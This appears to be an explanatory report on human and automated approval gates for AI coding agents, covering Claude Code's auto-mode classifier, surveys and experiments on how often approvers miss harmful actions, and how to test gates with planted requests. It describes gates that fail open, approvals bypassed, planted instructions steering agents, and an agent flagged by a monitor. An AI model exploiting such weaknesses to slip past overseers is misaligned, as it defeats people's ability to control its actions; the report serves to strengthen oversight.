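The second stage removes most of the false refusals but lets more dangerous actions through. A false refusal rate of 0.4 per cent is low, but a session that sends 100 harmless calls to the classifier still has about a one-in-three chance of at least one false refusal if the errors are independent. The agent usually then finds another way to do the task, so a false refusal is much less disruptive than it would be if a person had to resolve it.

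The 17 per cent figure is based on only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. The cases came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they exclude any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) without meaning to let it overwrite the shared history. The person who gave that instruction would know whether it covered the overwrite.

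Anthropic has changed the classifier since March, partly in response to tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The 0.4 and 89 per cent figures may therefore describe different versions of the classifier, so combining them into a single score would be a mistake.

### Anthropic's interest in the result

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published the experiment in the announcement that made auto mode the default for most subscribers. The announcement promotes auto mode as a way to leave the agent running for hours and says that business customers who adopted it ship about 25 per cent more code changes. Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't make the figures wrong, and the gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent is far too large to be chance. But the choice of testers, commands and prompts could account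 for some of it, and an independent team should repeat the experiment.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The comparison covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't measure the rate of harm in ordinary use.

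Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, though this advice goes against its commercial interest. In March it said auto mode was not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review" on such infrastructure. The experiment, however, measured ordinary review, which is often not careful.

### How developers say they decide

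Developers report similar habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time.

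Approvers' attention depends on the request. About three-quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6 per cent said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is sensible but offers little protection against a harmful change that looks routine. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of using an agent to save time.

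Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its requests for approval carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67 per cent among the other developers, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

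Of the surveyed developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. Wu and colleagues still found this association after accounting for how often and how long each developer had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action in the survey.

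In the survey, developers who inspected diffs, which show the old and new text of a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to production configuration without a close look. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives the approver something concrete to check, but the survey can't establish this, because people who inspect diffs may be more careful in general.

Both surveys rely on self-reports, and neither used a random sample. People probably overstate how carefully they read requests. Nearly half of Salerno's respondents said they read them carefully, but Anthropic's testers missed six of every seven dangerous commands.

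### Two experiments on noticing

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the actions that went too far and refused about 6 per cent of the actions the task required.

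In a second group, a model allowed 8 harmless actions and passed the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 cases of overreach. Participants in this group blocked 53.9 per cent of the overreach, so almost halving the number of prompts didn't help. But the study took only about 11 minutes, which is too short for much fatigue.

A third group set rules in advance to allow, forbid or be asked about each of four kinds of action. They chose to be asked in 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach when prompted. Their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who reviewed every action. Yan can't say why they approved so much. All three groups felt equally in control, so an approver's sense of control is a poor measure of how much she blocks.

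The overreach figures also mix trivial and serious cases. Of the people who approved every action, 88 per cent let the assistant phone the airport, which most travellers would forgive, but only 21 per cent let it announce their trip publicly.

The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* could read the agent's code, run it and question the agent. In 71 tasks, the code contained a defect that passed the supplied checks, and participants found and fixed it in 28, or 39 per cent. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on those where they failed.

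A visible failure made participants more alert, but perhaps only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people. If alertness does fade this quickly, an approver who has just caught a bad migration may return to her usual habits within a request or two.

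### Earlier research on warnings and rare events

Researchers had found most of these problems before coding agents existed. One is habituation, the decline in a person's response to something they see repeatedly. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) tracked people's responses to warnings on their phones for three weeks. People heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

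People do heed some warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Users clicked through fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malicious software and fake websites. For warnings about a site's security certificate, the figure was a third in Firefox and 70 per cent in Chrome. Design probably explains part of the difference between the browsers. The type of warning also matters, since certificate warnings were often false alarms. A gate that requires approval for every small change produces the kind of prompts that people learn to dismiss.

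Bank customers do a task closer to the approver's when a text message asks them to confirm a payment. AlZomai, AlFayyadh and colleagues (2008) tested this with a simulated online bank in *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization in Online Bank Security Systems*. About 20% of participants failed to notice when the account number in the message differed from the intended one in several digits, and about 60% failed to notice when it differed in one digit. Participants had the correct number and only needed to compare the two, which is simpler than judging whether a migration is harmful.

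Harmful requests are also rare, and people are worse at finding rare things. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 image in 100 did.

If approval works the same way, experiments in which many requests are harmful will overstate how often people catch them in production. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, half of the requests were harmful, and volunteers caught at least 45 per cent of those with every display. Anthropic's testers each saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, and 13.6 per cent of the testers caught it. Rarity probably contributed to this gap but can't explain all of it, because the people, tasks and displays also differed.

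Automation bias can also make approvers miss harmful changes. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flight task with an automated aid that pointed out most of the important events. Students with the aid noticed 59 per cent of the events it missed, while students without it noticed 97 per cent of the same events. An approver who gets used to a "low risk" label may likewise stop looking for risks the label leaves out. Over time, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), overseers may lose the skill to judge the work at all, and this can go unnoticed until something fails.

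### The signers at Bybit

Approvers can miss a harmful change even when their signing keys are secure. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. Several people had to sign the transaction, and they used hardware devices to do so. They believed they were approving a routine transfer between the company's own wallets, but they signed a different transaction. Because their signatures were valid, the transaction met the requirement for multiple approvals.

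### Green's argument against human oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms that governments use to make decisions. Many rely on officials to notice when an algorithm is wrong and overrule it. Green concluded from experimental research that people can't reliably do this, which he argues undermines such policies.

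Green also argued that policies requiring human oversight can do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm and shifts the blame for errors from the agency and the vendor to the official who failed to catch them. He would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before relying on it. If the same test were applied to approval gates, an organisation could not count the approver as a safeguard until it had measured how often she catches harmful changes.

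The officials in Green's examples often have a harder job than an approver. A judge has nothing to check an algorithm's prediction against when it predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date, but the owner of the orders database can check the query log to see whether another account reads the column. Green's argument therefore applies most strongly to requests that give the approver no evidence, and less to those that let her check the key claim.

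People who defend human approval usually reply that reviewers would make better decisions under better conditions, and they often propose sending fewer requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five requests a day with one who gets five hundred and has stopped reading by the three-hundredth. If reviewers tire in this way, safety is greatest when the gate escalates only some of the requests it could. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent among Anthropic's testers is consistent with this, but Yan's short experiment found no gain from fewer prompts. The testers also missed most dangerous commands early in their sessions, before they had much reason to be tired, so sending fewer requests can't fully solve the problem.

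Better displays have more direct support from Hossain's experiment, though even with the best one the volunteers approved a quarter of the harmful requests.

The evidence for using accountable experts as approvers is mixed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners resolved 17 per cent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no difference, so an organisation should choose approvers for their knowledge of the system rather than their familiarity with the tool. Accountability can also help. In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found less automation bias among people who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Yet in Wu's survey, developers of safety-critical systems, who are presumably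 highly accountable, reported more unexamined approvals than their peers.

These replies are compatible with Green's demand for evidence. Together they describe an approver who receives a few well-prepared requests about a system she knows and is responsible for. She may well do much better than Anthropic's testers, but none of these studies tested anyone in that position.

### Human and automated approvers

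Anthropic's experiment compared a classifier built for the task with people who had no particular reason to care about the task. A fair comparison would use the system's real owner as the human approver, give the owner and the classifier the same evidence and the same mix of requests, and report how many harmful changes each caught and how many harmless ones each refused.

Their access to evidence differs in practice. Claude Code's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations and the results of its tools, so that neither the agent nor text planted in a file can manipulate the classifier into a bad decision. As a result, the classifier can't check facts. For the original orders migration, its input would be a vague instruction to tidy up the database and a command to drop a column. It might well block the command, since dropping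 a column is hard to undo and nobody had asked for it. But if the engineer had written "drop discount_code", the classifier would have little reason to block the command, because its input wouldn't show that the finance job reads the column.

The limitation comes from this design, not from models in general. In the tests of 15 models described earlier, automated approvers caught 98 per cent of attacks when trusted code showed them the exact change. A person who sees only a command has the same limitation as the classifier, unless she already knows about the finance job.

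An automated approver doesn't tire and can read every request at once. But if it misjudges one kind of migration, it will probably misjudge that kind on every system where it runs, whereas different people tend to miss different things. It also can't be held accountable for its decisions or provide the proof of human approval that some laws and contracts require.

Using both a classifier and a human approver doesn't simply add their strengths, because the classifier makes the person's task harder. Suppose a classifier with the error rates Anthropic reported in March screens the 10,000 requests in the earlier example, and a person reads everything it allows. The classifier would stop about 41 of the 50 harmful requests and wrongly refuse about 40 harmless ones. The person would then have to find 8 or 9 harmful changes among more than 9,900 requests, or about 1 in 1,170 instead of 1 in 200.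 She would also know that a machine had already passed these requests, and the remaining harmful changes would include the ones that are hardest to recognise.

It would be better for the classifier to review routine changes and for a person to review the few that are hard to undo or have wide effects, whether or not the classifier objects. This matches Anthropic's own advice on production infrastructure.

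## Testing a gate before and after it goes live

Published catch rates were measured with other people, tasks and displays, so an organisation has to test its own gate. The first test is whether the gate blocks unapproved changes, because an attentive approver can't prevent harm if the change runs regardless of her decision.

### An approval queue that failed its audit

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a queue for actions that an agent could prepare but that only a person was meant to release. Jarmak's audit found that some scripts skipped the check if a component they needed was missing, and that commands could run without the validation the gate was meant to apply. The system could therefore report that approval existed while an action bypassed the person.

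Another of Jarmak's systems had a similar fault. A script was supposed to stop an agent from changing code until it had reproduced the bug it was trying to fix. On a machine that lacked one required program, the script stopped enforcing the rule. Engineers call this failing open. A gate should fail closed, so that nothing runs when part of the gate is broken.

Jarmak gives no counts, so these cases don't show how common such faults are. But a demonstration on a healthy system would not have revealed either fault, because both appeared only when something was missing.

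### Five enforcement tests

The tests should run in a copy of production with the same gate, executor and permissions because, as Jarmak points out, a test that damages production when the gate fails is itself an incident. For the online shop, the tester could submit the orders migration and check the table's structure before and after each test. The tester should read the structure directly from the database rather than rely on the gate's log, since a faulty gate may also keep a faulty log.

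| Test | Expected result | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The approver refuses the request | The request closes as refused and the table stays at version 318 | The column disappears, or the executor can still claim the request |
| Nobody answers before the deadline | The gate rejects the request and a late approval has no effect | The migration runs, or the gate accepts an approval after the deadline |
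| The approver accepts, but the executor starts only after the approval expires | The executor refuses to run the migration | The migration runs because the executor checked the expiry too early or not at all |
| The tester alters one character of the script after approval | The digests differ and neither version runs | The altered script runs |
| The tester switches off the gate service, once before the decision and once after it | The executor runs nothing while it can't reach the gate | The executor treats the missing answer as a yes |

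A sixth test should approve an unaltered migration and confirm that it runs exactly once. An executor with the wrong database password would pass the other five tests, because it could never change anything.

The gate service usually has several parts, such as the signature check, the policy rules and the record of used approvals. The tester should disable them one at a time, since a gate that blocks all changes when the whole service is down may still let unapproved changes through when only one part is down. The tester should also attempt the migration from the agent's account, bypassing the gate, and confirm that the database rejects it.

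The approver's permissions need testing too. Jarmak recommends testing with the account the approver normally uses, not an administrator's. An approver on night duty may find that she can refuse a pending request but lacks permission to cancel one already in the executor's queue.

The shop needs to repeat all these tests after any change to the gate, the executor or their permissions. In production, it can add a weekly probe in which the approver always refuses a harmless request, such as one to create an empty scratch table. If the table appears anyway, the gate has failed, but nobody has lost any data.

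### Planted requests

Once the gate enforces the approver's decisions, the organisation can test them. It can write a harmful request, called a planted request, and mix it in with the real ones to see whether the approver refuses it.

Many airports use a long-standing version of this test called threat image projection, which adds pre-recorded X-ray images of weapons to the images of passengers' bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that airports do this to improve detection, because real weapons are rare, and to identify screeners who miss too many threats. US clinical laboratories must likewise process samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory doesn't.

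In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose a similar measure for companies that let AI agents do research: the share of deliberately flawed agent proposals that staff override. They found no published test of this kind for the people who review alerts from those companies' automated monitors.

An approval gate must keep planted test requests from running even if the approver accepts them. Anthropic's experiment changed only the displayed text, which won't work for a gate that binds each approval to the displayed change. Each planted request therefore needs its own record, and an approver who fails to catch it will put a genuine signature on a harmful change.

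If an approver signs a planted change, two separate barriers can keep the executor from running it. The gate can put a test label in the purpose field of the signed challenge, and the executor can reject every label except the one for real approvals. The gate can also keep the planted change out of the store from which the executor takes its work. The tester should approve several planted requests in the copy of production and confirm that each barrier works with the other switched off.

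### Harmless twins

Each planted harmful request needs a harmless counterpart that looks much the same but lacks the fact that makes the change dangerous. Without these, an approver who refuses everything would catch every planted request. For the orders database, the harmful request might drop a column that finance_monthly read last week. The harmless one would drop the same column, but finance_monthly would have been reading from a new table for three months, and the log would show no other reader of the old column.

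The score is the catch rate on the harmful versions minus the false refusal rate on their harmless twins. An approver who refuses everything scores zero (100 − 100), as does one who approves everything (0 − 0). An approver who catches 60 per cent of the harmful versions and wrongly refuses 10 per cent of the twins scores 50 points. The two versions should go to the same person weeks apart, or to different people, so that nobody can compare them.

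*SEAM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, shows how to check such pairs. Two people looked at single pages from each task and judged whether each page alone revealed a risk. They said yes in 2 of 144 judgments for pages found only in the harmful version and 3 of 144 for pages found only in the harmless one, so the danger was visible only in the task as a whole. An organisation can run the same check by showing colleagues one field of a planted request at a time. If the target field alone reveals whether the request is harmful, the test measures whether the approver recognises a suspicious name.

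Neither person in the *SEAM* check would have carried out a harmful task as instructed, but they often disagreed about whether to refuse or to stop and ask. The gate's scoring rules should therefore state in advance that a question about the dangerous fact, such as "does finance still use this?", counts as a catch. When an approver asks such a question, the gate should immediately reveal that the request is a test, so that the approver doesn't contact the finance team about a migration that doesn't exist.

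Some planted requests should come with a confident explanation from the agent, because real mistakes often do. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people's AI agents had secretly been told to favour one option, and people chose that option 86 per cent of the time.

### How many planted requests a test needs

For a catch rate p and a margin of error d, the number of planted requests needed at 95 per cent confidence is about

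n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

If the catch rate is near 60 per cent and the organisation wants to know it to within 10 percentage points, it needs about 93 planted requests (3.84 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.01). At three a week, that takes 31 weeks. Halving the margin to 5 points would take four times as many requests, or nearly two and a half years.

Five approvers who each receive three planted requests a week would produce 93 results in about seven weeks. Those results would give a team average, and an average of 60 per cent could include someone who approves everything. Each person would have judged only about 19 planted requests, which leaves a margin of error of roughly 22 points on an individual score.

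Testing reveals a bad gate much sooner. Suppose the organisation needs a catch rate of at least 80 per cent and the approver catches only four of the first ten planted requests. An approver with a true catch rate of 80 per cent would catch four or fewer less than 1 per cent of the time. The organisation can start looking for the cause after four weeks, although it will need many more planted requests to confirm that a fix has worked.

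The result also applies only to the kinds of harm included in the test. Past incidents and near misses are the best source of planted requests, because invented harmful changes may be easier to spot than real ones.

### How planting affects the approver

Planting harmful requests makes them more common in the approver's queue. If she receives 150 real requests a week and 1 in 200 is harmful, she sees fewer than one harmful request a week on average. Adding three planted harmful requests and their harmless twins each week raises the harmful share from 0.5 to about 2.4 per cent.

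That may make her more alert, but perhaps not by much, because 2.4 per cent is still well within the range where people miss rare targets. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people searching for rare targets also look at fewer objects, decide faster that nothing is there and raise fewer false alarms. Raising the share much further would take up too much of the approver's time and probably make her refuse more harmless requests, which the twins would reveal.

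Pistillo and colleagues warn that tests with planted requests probably overstate real detection, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. The problem is smallest if planted requests look exactly like real ones and the planting never stops. The approver then has to treat every request as a possible test, and any extra care she takes also protects production. If the planting stops after 31 weeks, the detection rate was measured under conditions that no longer exist.

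Test requests are hard to keep realistic. According to Riz à Porta and colleagues, projected weapons sometimes look wrong because of image artefacts or implausible scenes, which could make the system less effective. An approver might similarly recognise a planted request by an out-of-sequence request number or an unfamiliar agent name. Approvers who learn to spot these signs will score well on the tests without getting better at reviewing real changes.

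Secret tests can also damage trust. The organisation should tell approvers that planting happens, roughly how often, and who can see individual results. It should show them the answer straight after each decision so they learn from it. If managers use the scores for discipline, approvers have a reason to warn each other and to refuse anything doubtful. The organisation should pause planting during outages, when reviewing a planted change could delay a real repair.

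Planted requests can't show how often agents propose harmful changes, because the organisation chose how many to send. To estimate that rate, someone has to investigate a random sample of real requests, including approved ones, far more thoroughly than an approver could.

### Measures from everyday use

Real requests provide daily evidence of how well the gate works, although each measure can have a harmless explanation as well as a worrying one. AWS recommends logging who made the decision, the times of the notification and response, the decision itself, and whether the request was escalated. The gate should also log when the approver opened the request, so that an hour spent in a meeting isn't mistaken for an hour spent reading the request carefully.

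| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Decision time against length of request | Approvals too fast for anyone to have read the text | An expert may already know the change, and a slow approver may have been away from the desk |
| Details opened | Evidence that nobody uses | Opening a log doesn't mean reading it |
| Reasons for refusal | Whether approvers find harm or just incomplete requests | People pick the quickest reason on a list |
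| Objections overruled and later proved right | Warnings that approvers wrongly dismiss | Refused changes never run, so nobody learns whether those objections were right |
| Harm after approval | Dangerous changes that the approver missed | Some harm appears late or never gets traced to the change |

Decision time is most useful when compared with the length of the request. At 240 words a minute, a 100-word request takes 25 seconds to read and an 800-word one takes over three minutes. If an approver spends about ten seconds on each, she isn't reading the long ones. Jarmak cautions that speed isn't negligence, so a fast decision is a reason to check the approver's results on planted requests, not to accuse her.

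Planted requests can also show which details matter. If approvers who open the query log catch most of the harmful migrations and the others catch few, the log's main finding probably belongs on the first screen.

If approvers can edit requests, the gate should count edited approvals separately. Jarmak gives the example of a reviewer who approves every database query, but only after correcting its date range or the customer it applies to. The approval rate is 100 per cent, yet without the reviewer the agent would have made a serious error every time.

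Measuring harm requires a follow-up period longer than the slowest process that depends on the system. If a migration ran on 8 October and broke the finance job on 1 November, a 14-day follow-up would record it as a success. The organisation should also measure how long it takes to limit the harm. Pistillo and colleagues divide this time into three parts: until a monitor flags the problem, until a person looks at it, and until someone fixes it. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run didn't stop for another two and a half hours, so faster review would have saved very little of the total time.

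### Why 97 per cent approval proves nothing

In the earlier example of 10,000 requests, an attentive team and a careless one had almost the same approval rate. With a base rate b, a catch rate c and a false refusal rate f, that rate is

1 − bc − (1 − b)f

The approval rate alone can't determine the share of requests that are harmful, the catch rate or the false refusal rate. If 1 per cent of requests are harmful, an approval rate of 97 per cent is consistent with any catch rate from zero (with about 3 per cent of harmless requests refused) to 100 per cent (with about 2 per cent refused).

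A record without harm is better evidence, but it takes many approvals to show that the harm rate is low. If 1 per cent of approved changes caused harm, the chance of seeing none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. After 300 harmless approvals, the organisation can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the harm rate is below about 1 per cent, which at 5,000 approvals a year could mean up to about 50 harmful changes. The usual shortcut for calculating this limit is to divide 3 by the number of harmless approvals, so ruling out a rate above 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 of them.

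The calculation assumes that someone would have noticed any harm and that all the approvals were for similar changes under similar conditions. Jarmak notes that a track record applies to only one configuration, so the agent's reliability is uncertain again after a change of model or instructions. Three hundred clean server restarts are not evidence that the agent can safely replace passwords. Where failures are rare and severe, an organisation may never accumulate enough approvals to justify giving the agent more authority.

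### Deciding whether to change the gate

The organisation should set its thresholds before it sees the results, or a disappointing catch rate may start to look acceptable. The numbers below are examples for the online shop.

| Decision | Finding that justifies it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the agent's changes | A change runs without a valid approval | One confirmed failure |
| Tighten the gate | Harmful changes pass through the automatic tier, and approvers catch at least 80% of what they see | Weekly samples of automatic changes, plus planted requests |
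| Redesign the request or change the approver | The catch rate is clearly below 80%, or false refusals are clearly above 10% | Planted requests with twins, and a record of the details opened |
| Automate approval for one type of change | Harm is rare and easy to undo, and the automated approver does at least as well as people | About 3,000 harmless approvals of that type, a tested undo, and results on the same planted requests |
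| Remove the gate | Approvers still can't tell harmful requests from their twins after a redesign, or technical limits already contain the harm | A full set of planted requests, or a test of those limits |

A catch rate can vary by chance, but suspension does not require statistics, because an executor that runs a refused migration even once has a defect that somebody must find.

Sending more changes to a person after an incident helps only if that person would have caught the harmful one. If approvers catch 40 per cent of harmful changes, the extra requests will mostly add to their workload. AWS recommends checking the measures regularly for signs of fatigue and adjusting the risk tiers, which can mean sending people fewer requests.

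Google requires evidence of high precision before automating. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, it tests its incident agents every night on recent real incidents. A proposed repair counts as correct only if it matches the verified answer exactly, including the program and version to roll back. An automated approver suits such testing because it can judge thousands of planted requests and twins in a day. The results depend on the accuracy of the labels, so experts should check a sample that includes rare kinds of harm.

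Automated approval also needs a way to return to manual approval. Claude Code's auto mode does this after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The software developer Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but he wants more independent confirmation that it resists malicious instructions and prefers to run agents without access to anything they could seriously harm. An organisation that automates approval for a type of change should therefore also narrow the executor's permissions. Jarmak would never automate approval for irreversible changes with wide effects, however good the record.

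A shop can remove an approval gate and still control the risk in other ways. If approvers do no better than chance on deletions of customer data, the shop can forbid the agent to request them and leave the work to its engineers. If a 48-hour delay makes a deletion harmless, the shop can drop the approval step and test the restore every month instead.
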